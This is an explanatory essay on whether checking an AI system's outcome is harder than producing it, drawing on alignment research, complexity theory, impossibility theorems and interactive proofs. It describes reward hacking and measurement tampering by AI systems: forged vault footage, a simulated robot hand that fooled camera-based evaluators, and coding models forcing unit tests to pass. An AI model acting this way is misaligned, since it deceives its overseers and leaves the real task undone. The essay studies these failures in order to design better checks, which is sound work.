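# Is verifying that an outcome is real harder than producing it?

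## What is being compared when we ask whether checking is harder than producing?

Many machine-learning systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a score, and is adjusted so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. In a board game, the score is the result of the game. Most useful work has no such score, so developers measure something that usually goes along with success, such as whether code passes its tests or how long visitors stay on a website. A high score can then occur because the result was good or because something affected the measurement. The question is how the work of finding out which happened compares with the work of producing a good result.

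An *optimizer* is any process that searches for actions or outputs that score highly on some measure, such as a trained AI system or a sales team on commission. The *outcome* is the state of the world that people want to know about, and the *measurement* is the reading, test result or score they use to infer it.

In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, the comparison appears early on as an explicit assumption. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a user give feedback on outcomes, a second model learn to predict this feedback, and the system train on the second model's scores. The proposal relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. If so, people can train systems to do things they could never do themselves. The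 paper acknowledges exceptions. For instance, judging a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as answering the question, though asking for an explanation as well should restore the advantage. The paper also leaves the meaning of "easier" rather open. It could refer to labour, effort, the number of insights required, or something closer to the formal notion of computational difficulty.

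The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that the root of its author's disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is probably that Christiano regards checking solutions as generally easy. Someone who shares that view will be much happier to hand difficult work, including safety research, to AI systems than someone who doesn't.

### A diamond in a vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can see the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it. The system has a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. It also has a search, which runs many candidate sequences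 through the predictor and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges or to a model that imitates them. A person could follow some of these sequences step by step, but others are far too intricate.

Here the outcome is that the diamond is in the vault, and the measurement is the footage. The search ranks plans by footage alone. A plan that keeps the burglar out and a plan that fixes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens can therefore get the same rank, and so can a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. *Tampering* means producing a good measurement in this way, by corrupting the measuring process instead of achieving the outcome. (The predictor must in some sense represent the photograph in order to predict the footage. Getting a system to report such facts is the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which Friedl (2026) and four co-authors have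 since stated formally.)

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, rewrote the vault as thousands of short Python programs, where the gap between outcome and measurement is easy to see. The vault is a list, and the diamond is safe if a diamond object is still in the list after a "protector" and a "robber" have both acted. The three measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector puts in a rock as hard as the diamond and overwrites two of the vault's functions, so that one always returns a diamond's shine and the other always prints a diamond's name. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive.

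### Three costs

We are comparing the cost of achieving an outcome with the cost of faking it. Suppose the owner pays a security firm 200 for every night on which the footage shows the diamond. Guarding the diamond properly costs the firm 100 a night (the *achieving cost*), while forging the footage costs 10 (the *faking cost*). A firm that cares only about money will forge, because it clears 190 by forging and 100 by guarding. If the owner then installs a camera that costs the firm 300 a night to fool, forging loses money. The same firm, still caring only about money, will guard the diamond because faking now costs more than guarding.

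The *checking cost* is what it takes to tell which of the two happened, and it matters when faking is the cheaper route. Go back to the old camera. Say that a visit to the vault always settles the matter, and that the firm forfeits the night's fee if the owner finds the diamond gone. If the owner visits at random on a fraction *p* of nights, forging earns the firm 200(1 − *p*) − 10 on average, while guarding still earns 100. Forging stops paying once *p* passes 0.45. In general, with a fee *R*, an achieving cost *A* and a faking cost *F*, forging pays when

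*A* − *F* > *pR*.

What does this protection cost the owner, at 0.45 visits a night?

| Cost of one visit | Average checking bill per night | Compared with guarding (100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | trivial |
| 150 | 67.50 | cheaper, though one visit costs more than a night's guarding |
| 500 | 225 | more than twice as much, and more than the fee |

In the middle row, a single check costs more than producing the outcome, but the arrangement still works because the owner need not check every time. Checking can therefore be harder than producing in each individual case without making the arrangement fail. Whether it works depends on how large the penalty is and how much harm one undetected fake does before a visit exposes it. If a diamond is stolen, making the firm forfeit its fee does not bring it back. The sums above also assume that a visit never gives a wrong result.

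For an AI system in training, reward takes the place of the fee, and the costs become the search needed to find a plan and the capability needed to carry it out. The first two costs can still be compared in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers who select for good-looking predictions may inadvertently build powerful systems that corrupt the measurements. Training then reinforces the tampering, because the reward arrives whether or not the goal is achieved. Roger and colleagues give the example of a coding model trained with unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), which may learn to force the tests to pass instead of writing code that works. They also point out that checking can get harder as training goes on. When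 a model has only imitated human demonstrations, people understand what it does and can rule out tampering. After a long stretch of reinforcement learning, they may no longer be able to tell what its actions are for.

### What a check uses up

The difficulty of checking can't really be measured by one number, because checks use different resources. One is *computation*: the owner can run software over the footage to look for shadows that fall the wrong way or a clock that skips. Another is *trusted observations*, which are readings the owner knows the optimizer could not have influenced. Walking into the vault counts, if the owner is sure it is the right vault, and so does a camera that the security system was given no information about and cannot reach. A third is *expert time*. Even standing in front of the stone, the owner may need a gemmologist to say whether it is a diamond, and an engineer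 may need a week to work out what a thousand-step plan does to the wiring.

Computation, access and expertise can't always substitute for one another. A faster computer doesn't get a diamond's owner into the vault, and visiting the vault doesn't help much if the owner can't tell diamond from glass. Anyone who claims that checking is easy or hard should therefore specify which resource they mean. Analysing footage may take almost no computation and still leave the owner needing an observation that no one can make.

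The difficulty of checking also depends on the kind of case. On an ordinary night, with an honest system, the diamond is on its pedestal and a glance is enough. If the robber has chipped the stone or dropped it in the doorway, deciding whether the diamond is "in the vault" may take careful measurement and an argument about definitions. The owner can often avoid that work by rejecting the borderline result and asking for one that is clearly good. But this doesn't help when somebody has built a result to look good, because it won't look borderline.

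Experience with the first sort of case is a poor guide to the last. If only one bad plan in 10,000 produces footage that fools the judges, they will almost always catch a bad plan that turns up by accident. But a search that goes through a million bad plans will find about a hundred that fool them, and if it ranks plans by how good the footage looks, it will put those hundred above the other bad plans. The judges are as sharp as before, but the search now selects which plans reach them.

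### A false reading and a badly chosen goal

An undeserved high score can come from an accurate measurement. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

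The boat hit all the targets it was credited with, and an auditor would have found the count correct. The problem was that the designers had asked for the wrong thing. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, and the boat is a case of it, though not a case of tampering. Checking the score further would not have revealed the problem, but watching the boat for a minute does. The vault is the opposite case, because the forgery there has made watching unreliable.

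*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the boat alongside a case that is closer to the vault. A simulated robot hand was learning to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had asked for the right thing but were misled about whether it had happened.

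*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes influencing the rule that turns information into reward from influencing the information that goes into the rule, and separates both from exploiting a bad rule. In one example, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. The rule, which rewards arrival, is fine, but its input is false. The paper also notes that when an agent holds a picture in front of a camera, the camera still accurately records what is in front of it, but the footage no longer reflects the fact people wanted to learn from it. A device can therefore work perfectly and still give a false reading in the sense that matters here.

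The line is not always sharp, and Roger and colleagues show that the vault example can fall on either side of it. Forged footage satisfies a badly chosen rule if the developers wrote "reward the appearance of a diamond", but it is false input to a good rule if they wrote "reward a diamond in the vault". We can keep the two questions apart by fixing the outcome first, then asking whether the measurement of it is accurate. Checking the measurement cannot establish whether that outcome was the right one to want.

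### Terms from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how much computation problems require, and it has the most exact language for comparing checking with finding. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as *n*² or *n*³. Imagine that the vault has 100 switches, each either on or off. Simulating one setting of the switches might take *n*³ steps, or a million, which a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, roughly 10³⁰, and trying them all would take about 40 trillion years even at a billion *settings* a second. Theorists treat polynomial time as feasible and this kind of exponential growth as infeasible. The distinction is crude, since an algorithm that takes *n*⁵⁰ steps is polynomial but useless in practice,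 yet it has been productive. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) summarizes the well-known P versus NP problem in a footnote as whether a problem is solvable in polynomial time whenever it is verifiable in polynomial time.

A *worst-case* statement concerns the hardest input of a given size, while an *average-case* statement concerns a typical input from a specified source. A problem can be easy on average but very hard in the worst case. Which statement is relevant depends on where the inputs come from. If an opponent chooses them, the worst case is relevant because the opponent will pick hard ones. Christiano and colleagues apply their own worst-case standard to the training methods they propose. A "builder" proposes a method, a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails, and one coherent failure counts against the method, however unlikely that world is.

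The *prover* makes a claim, may be lying, and usually has more resources than the *verifier*, who must decide whether to believe the claim. In the vault, the AI system is the prover and the owner is the verifier. The prover may supply a *certificate*, extra information that makes a true claim quick to check, as a filled-in grid does for the claim that a sudoku has a solution. A good check needs *completeness*, which means that a prover with a true claim can get it accepted, and *soundness*, which means that a false claim almost never gets through, whatever the prover does. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier can accept every claim to be perfectly complete or reject every claim to be perfectly sound. The camera in the vault is complete, since a diamond that is there shows up on it, but it isn't sound.

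Repeating a check can make it very unlikely that the verifier will accept a false claim, as long as each run is an independent chance to catch it. If a check lets a false claim through half the time, and the verifier repeats the check with fresh random choices, the claim survives 20 runs about once in a million. Watching the same forged footage 20 times doesn't reduce the risk this way, because whatever fooled the owner the first time is still there.

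## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

Suppose the vault's owner now has a complete and accurate wiring diagram, so the only resource that can run short is computation. The vault still has 100 switches, and simulating one setting of them is still quick. The owner can ask several kinds of question about the diagram, and a hint from somebody who already knows the answer helps much more with some kinds than with others.

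The easiest question is whether the door stays locked with the switches as they are now. We can answer it by running one simulation. Yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time make up the class *P*.

A burglar with a diagram of the lock would want to know whether any setting opens the door. Every known method needs an exponentially long search on some diagrams, but a burglar who has found a setting that works can write it down, and anyone can confirm it with one simulation. The class *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate like this that can be checked in polynomial time. Any question that can be answered in polynomial time (the class P) is also in NP, because the verifier can work out the answer and ignore the certificate. Most theorists believe that NP contains more than P, which would mean that some answers are easy to confirm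 but hard to find.

The owner wants to know the reverse: does the door stay locked under *every* setting? A "no" has a short certificate, namely a setting that opens the door. A "yes" is a claim about all 10³⁰ settings, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate for it that works on every diagram. Questions whose "no" answers have certificates form the class *coNP*. So NP promises a certificate for "here is one that works", and promises nothing for "nothing is wrong anywhere". (Particular diagrams can still be easy. If the door can't open without a certain wire and somebody has cut it, pointing at the wire is enough.)

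Now suppose a guard and the burglar take turns, each setting the next switch on or off until all 100 are set. Can the guard keep the door locked whatever the burglar does? A winning strategy written out in full would need a reply to every possible sequence of the burglar's 50 moves, and there are 2⁵⁰ sequences, about a million billion. A computer can answer the question with modest memory by following one line of play to the end, noting the result and reusing the space, but this may take exponential time. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP.

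### Making an example and judging one

Much of the confidence that checking is easier than finding comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that NP therefore shows only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample comes from outside NP. It is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as "print 7, then stop", but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

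Alan Turing argued that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose an algorithm *D* could. We could then write a program *G* that runs *D* on *G*'s own text, loops forever if *D* outputs "halts", and stops if *D* outputs "never halts". *D*'s output about *G* would be wrong in either case.

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests a milder example, in which judging is possible but slow. Multiplying two prime numbers takes moments, even if each has 1,000 digits. Someone given only the product would find it much harder to check that it has exactly two prime factors. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, so it has at least two, but nobody has published a fast way to rule out a third. Even small numbers show the difficulty. Only one of 8,633 and 8,303 has exactly two prime factors, and dividing 8,633 by 2, 3, 5 and so on finds no factor until 89, the twenty-fourth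 prime.

In both examples, the maker can make the judge's job easy. For the number, the maker supplies the factors, 89 and 97, and the judge multiplies them and checks that each is prime. (The other number is 19 × 19 × 23.) For the program, the maker states that it stops within 5,000 steps, and the judge runs it for that many steps to check. If the program runs too long for that, the maker can point to a counter that starts at a whole number, drops by one on each pass through the loop, and ends the loop at zero.

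Makers tend to have such certificates because they know how they made the object. Another comment on the post generalizes this. Suppose a quick process made an object using *N* random bits. A judge without help faces 2^*N* possible histories, but a judge who has the right *N* bits can replay the process and confirm that it produces the object. So if a quick process always yields objects with some property, whoever runs it can also certify the property quickly by sharing the bits.

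But the maker may want to keep the record secret, as people do when the two primes protect their messages. More importantly for AI, the record doesn't show that a result is good unless the judge knows that the process yields only good results. For example, a neural network's output has a complete record of billions of additions and multiplications. Repeating them shows that the network produced the output, but not that the output is any good.

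A more technical comment defends the intuition that Wentworth attacks. P and NP classify questions, and a question can have many *proof systems*, each with a format for certificates and a procedure for checking them. In a badly chosen system, checking can take more computation than finding. But we may choose the best system, and we can always use one with an empty certificate, where the verifier runs the finder's own algorithm. For a purely computational question, then, checking never has to take more computation than finding the answer.

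That does limit how much work checking can take, but only relative to the work of answering a question about a given object. Someone who multiplies two primes chooses the object and never has to answer such a question. The limit also assumes that the verifier can do as much computation as the finder did, so it is of little help to someone with a laptop who must check the work of a data centre.

### Sand piles and subtle flaws

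Wentworth draws practical conclusions from the difficulty of checking. If he picked a random object in his house and researched it, he writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice, manufacturers have no reason to improve it. He expects the same from safety research that people hand over to AI systems. (One commenter reports the opposite experience with popular goods: closer study mostly turns up clever features.)

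One commenter on the earlier post defends Christiano's side with everyday examples. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. On this view, the halting example shows only that borderline cases are hard. Anyone asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can do it by making a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a decision about exactly what "tall" means, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it.

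The reply on Wentworth's side is that an adversary's work, like the forged footage, won't look borderline, so the judge won't think to send it back. On this view, everyday experience also makes checking seem easier than it is, because people mostly outsource jobs whose results they can check. Reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter on the other side replies that nobody would write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

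Much of this disagreement is about whether the check has to find one flaw or all of them. Suppose a contractor has left 20 flaws, and an inspector has a 90 percent chance of spotting each one, independently of the others. The inspector is practically certain to find at least one, which is enough to dismiss the contractor. But the chance of finding all 20 is only about 12 percent, so the inspection will probably fail if a single remaining flaw is enough to let a burglar in.

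The strongest point on Christiano's side is that when someone claims a particular line of code lets an intruder in, the claim is usually easy to confirm. The commenter grants that it is hard to tell whether software is secure, since an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender must cover everything. But AI systems could search for flaws, and people would only have to judge what they report. In the terms above, security is a coNP sort of question, and the proposal uses the short certificates for "no". As a counterexample, the commenter asks for software with a hole that remains hard to recognise even after someone points it out.

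Two objections come up in the thread. The first is that the procedure never reaches "yes". A system reports a flaw, people fix it, the system reports another, and eventually the reports stop. They may have stopped because the software is sound, or because the system can't find the remaining flaws, or because it won't reveal them. (Setting a second AI system to argue against the first is one attempt to make silence informative.)

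The second objection is that people would mostly fail to notice the counterexamples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The commenter answers that we can look for intermediate cases, where recognising a flaw takes one, ten or a hundred hours. In software, someone who can't explain a vulnerability can still demonstrate it by breaking in. The commenter also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

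Contest entries are short, so they are weak evidence about checking a million lines of code. But a case from mathematics supports both sides. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood showed where it failed in 1890. The error was easy to confirm once Heawood had pointed it out, but finding it took eleven years, even though Kempe wasn't trying to hide anything. An AI system that points out flaws would have helped a good deal, as long as it was able and willing to find this one.

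Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, makes the stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if an AI output is powerful enough to secure humanity's future, people can't check it before using it. He argues that the AI would search among options people haven't considered, so they couldn't foresee what its plan would do. A comment on Wentworth's post relates two such worries to complexity classes. Checking that a plan is free of hidden messages is more like a coNP problem. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plot to take over the world is closer to PSPACE, because the answer depends on every move that could follow.

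These comparisons are loose, but they suggest why reading a plan is a poor way to check it. They are no reason to think that people can't check *any* output beyond their own abilities. Yudkowsky's argument relies on consequences that are hard to foresee, but whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on its consequences.

### Which tasks come with an easy check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. The examples below are his, but the explanations in the last column are not.

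| Checking compared with solving | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Much quicker | A sudoku; a website like Instagram; a question whose answer takes hundreds of web pages to find | There is one candidate and a few conditions to test |
| About the same | Adding two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs | The check repeats the work |
| Much slower | An essay full of factual claims; a new diet | Each claim needs its own check, or the check needs years of observation |

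Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Easy verification helps training because reinforcement learning needs many scores, which quick checks can supply.

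He also observes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes marking a competition problem trivial, and good test cases let a reviewer check code without reading it. The preparation takes effort, but it is worthwhile when there are thousands of solutions to check.

Where a task falls in the table depends on what the checker wants to know. A layperson can see within minutes that a photo-sharing site uploads photos, but would need help to find out whether a stranger can read its users' private messages, and even an expert might miss a security flaw. The same is true of Wei's other main example, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests many candidate solutions, looked for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. It is easy to check that a given arrangement fits and to rank two arrangements by size. This can show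 that an arrangement is better than earlier ones, which is enough for training, but it can't prove that a smaller one is impossible.

The law therefore predicts progress on whatever the check measures. Wei's fourth property, that the check should track quality closely, matters most when an optimizer produces the solution. A set of unit tests is fast, scalable and unambiguous, but a coding model that has learned to force the tests to pass will get a perfect score whether or not its code works.

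### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several recent papers prove that no general method can certify AI systems. Most rely on Turing's argument about halting or on *Rice's theorem* of 1953, which extends that argument to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Even with a perfect definition of acceptable output, no single verifier can determine for every possible AI model whether all its outputs will be acceptable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways no algorithm can determine in advance. *The Ineliminable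 Anchor* (2026) proves that no single procedure can take the description of any system and always judge correctly whether that system will stay safe forever. The paper adds that simulation can check whether a system stays safe over any fixed period.

Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the most detailed treatment in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, with one rule being that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens, but it cannot confirm every case of compliance. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program complies exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote. In his simulations, it passed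 every test of up to a million steps.

For some other rules, the gatekeeper can't confirm every violation either. Examples are a rule that the program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives, and a rule that it must eventually answer every customer. Under the second rule, if a customer hasn't had an answer yet, the program may just be slow.

A longer rulebook would still miss some safe programs. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be wrong, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is about as long as the rulebook.

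If only a program's first *T* steps matter, the gatekeeper can in principle check it by running it for *T* steps. But a program can run the gatekeeper's procedure on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. A gatekeeper who is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about *T* steps, so reading the code can't always be faster than running it in isolation.

To estimate how often an ordinary program would cause this trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Watching each program for 64 steps missed two unsafe ones, and watching for 128 missed none, excluding a few programs whose status he couldn't establish. He then tested eight gatekeepers against programs written specifically to defeat them. The one that used the whole time allowance was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. Random programs aren't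 a model of what AI systems write, but the vault's judges face the same contrast between accidental fakes and selected ones.

Some of the theorems cover less than their titles suggest. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast for every general AI system. Yet under his results, an exhaustive search can still certify any one fixed, finite system. The obstacle is then computing time, which depends on the system and can be prohibitive. Chess, for example, has around 10⁴⁴ positions, and visiting a billion of them a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years.

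He also proves that a system can pass every round of testing while misbehaving on inputs outside the test set. The proof covers only verifiers that see how the system behaves on finitely many inputs, not those that read its code or receive a proof about it. This gap also weakens his argument that an adequate supervisor must itself be a general AI, and so equally impossible to certify, because a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than whatever wrote them.

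Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer, and that people assume to be accurate. They write a program that asks the system whether the program itself always stops, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. Answering yes would make the answer false, so an accurate system can't do it. People who trust the system can work this out and conclude that the program stops, so they can solve an easy problem that the system can't. This limit is real, but the problem was built around the system's own answer, and failing to solve it may not matter for checking a bridge design.

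*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims more than it proves. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan's theorem is that a sound formal system can't prove any statement of the form "this string complies with the policy *and* its complexity exceeds *n*" once *n* is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through the proofs, find the first such statement and print the string. That program needs only a fixed amount of text plus the number *n*, which takes 20 bits when *n* is a million. For large *n*, the program would be shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement that the string's complexity exceeds *n*.

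The only difficulty is proving that the string is complex. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all complex strings that comply, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that the string must start with 0. Half of all strings comply, most of them extremely complex, and a verifier can certify any of them by checking the first digit.

Even where the theorems are sound, they are about the worst case. Großmann (2026) says this in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, where he argues that general guarantees are out of reach. He collects many hardness results, including a proof that verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. These results don't mean that every restricted system is hard to verify.

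A maker who wants to be checked can take advantage of that. Melo and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that designers can start with a finite set of components and operations proved acceptable, and assemble infinitely many systems that are acceptable by construction. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that gatekeepers need only a checkable list that includes every program they must admit and none they must refuse, so they don't have to classify every program. When the Linux kernel loads small extension programs, for example, a verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

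Designers can also change the rule to one that is easier to check. It may be impossible to confirm that a program "never leaks anything", but a short record of its actions can show that it "calls the audit routine before writing any file".

However, the gatekeeper also rejects some good work. When Pérez-Acle tried a very crude list on complete sets of tiny model systems, the list admitted 72 percent of the safe systems with three internal states and only 47 percent of those with five. Whether this is acceptable depends on the task. Rejecting a safe kernel extension does little harm, because its author can rewrite it.

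Checking is much harder for neural networks, because the numbers inside them are set by training, not assembled from proven parts. Melo and colleagues note that a network that always finishes its calculation on inputs of *L* bits can in principle be checked by trying all 2^*L* inputs. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that means about 10²³⁶ inputs. They propose instead to run a judging program on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. This works if someone can write the judging program, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty.

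### Proofs that a machine can check

Checking is easiest when the solution is a formal proof, written in a language so exact that a computer can confirm each step. The program only has to check that every line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, which takes no insight and doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. If the checker has no bug that a false proof could exploit, an adversary gains nothing by making an argument persuasive.

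Such a proof can also show that no case fails. The observation that the counter drops by one on each pass covers all of the infinitely many starting values. Complexity theory doesn't guarantee that every true claim has a short proof of this kind, but a maker can look for designs that have one.

Finding a solution can take far more effort than checking it. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. A computer checked the proof, which didn't require retracing the agents' failed attempts or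 knowing how they found the idea. Readers therefore have excellent grounds for believing a proof well beyond what they could have produced.

Formal proofs about software used to take too much work for most purposes. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. If AI systems can write both programs and proofs, customers can demand both, and the policy of sending back anything unclear becomes much more realistic.

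Proofs in ordinary prose don't have this advantage. *Even more on AI and math* predicts a flood of AI-generated proofs and says there are probably too few people to understand them all in depth. When a proof is formal, people only have to read the statement at the top and decide whether it expresses what they wanted to know.

That remaining work can be considerable. One of Anthropic's results is that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A reader who remembers this as "the library is secure" has forgotten most of the conditions. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of someone who outsources part of an app. They could ask for a formal proof that the code does what they want, but specifying what they want in a formal language tends to take at least as much work as writing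 the code.

The same commenter imagines a shopper who receives a purported proof that a certain fridge is the best one for them, given their long-term values. The shopper couldn't check the proof, because they don't understand their own values well enough to recognise a false assumption about them. Another commenter objects that this isn't a hard problem in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is hard in that sense, but anyone can describe a slow method that would work, whereas nobody can describe any method for choosing the fridge.

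*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes another limit. The speaker considers verification an important part of AI safety, but doubts that explicitly written software will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it doesn't, there will still be risky systems that nobody has built in a provable way.

Proofs about physical equipment also depend on assumptions that no proof checker examines. Someone could prove that the vault's control program never unlocks the door at night, and the proof would hold for any machine that runs the program as written. But the owner needs evidence from the vault to know whether its machine does.

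## Can a more capable but untrusted helper make checking cheap?

A verifier who can ask unpredictable questions can check much more than one who only reads a finished formal proof, even if whoever answers is far more capable than the verifier and may be lying.

Suppose the vault's owner can't tell diamond from glass. Two stones lie on a table, and a gemmologist whom the owner doesn't trust claims that they are different. The owner turns away with the stones, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, puts them back and asks whether they have changed places. If the stones really differ, the gemmologist gets it right every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, and repeating the test will soon expose her. The owner doesn't need her to be honest, but does need her not to see the coin. (The test shows that the stones differ, not which one is the diamond.)

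This is a small *interactive proof*. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins, the prover has unlimited computing power, and they exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. The exchange must be complete and sound, with only a small chance that the verifier accepts a false claim.

### Counting without counting

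Nobody knows a short certificate that always works for claims like "the door stays locked under every setting of the switches." An interactive proof can establish such a claim, and one called the *sum-check protocol* can establish exactly how many settings open the door.

Take a vault with three switches, whose door opens if switch 1 is on and at least one of switches 2 and 3 is on. Three of the eight settings open it. We first turn the wiring into arithmetic, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

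*g* = *x*₁(*x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃)

This equals 1 when the door opens and 0 when it doesn't, so adding up *g* over all eight settings gives the count. The trick is that *g* also has a value when a "switch" is set to 10 or 4, which means nothing for the vault. To keep the numbers small, everyone counts modulo 101, starting again from 0 on reaching 101. (Any prime larger than the number of settings will do.)

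Suppose a lying prover claims that the count is 2. The verifier asks for the sum of *g* over switches 2 and 3, with switch 1 left as an unknown *X*. The true answer is the line 3*X*, but the values at 0 and 1 of whatever line the prover sends must add up to the claimed count. Since 3*X* gives 3, the liar must send something else, such as 2*X*. The verifier now sets switch 1 to a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. This commits the liar to a remaining sum of 20, when the true sum is 30. The prover and verifier then do the same for the other two switches.

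| Round | True line | Liar's line | Liar's values at 0 and 1 must add up to | Random number | True value there | Liar's value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3*X* | 2*X* | 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 + 10*X* | 20*X* | 20 | 4 | 50 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 − 30*X* | 45 − 10*X* | 80 | 2 | 81 | 25 |

No unknowns remain, so the verifier puts 10, 4 and 2 into *g*. The result is −20, which is 81 modulo 101. The liar is committed to 25, so the verifier rejects the claim.

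The liar can succeed only by luck. Two different lines cross at one point at most, so in each round at most one of the 101 possible random numbers turns the false claim into a true one. Over three rounds, the liar's chance of success is at most about 3 percent. With 100 switches, a formula of the same kind and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, a false claim passes less than once in 10²⁸ attempts. The verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one calculation of *g*, instead of checking 10³⁰ settings.

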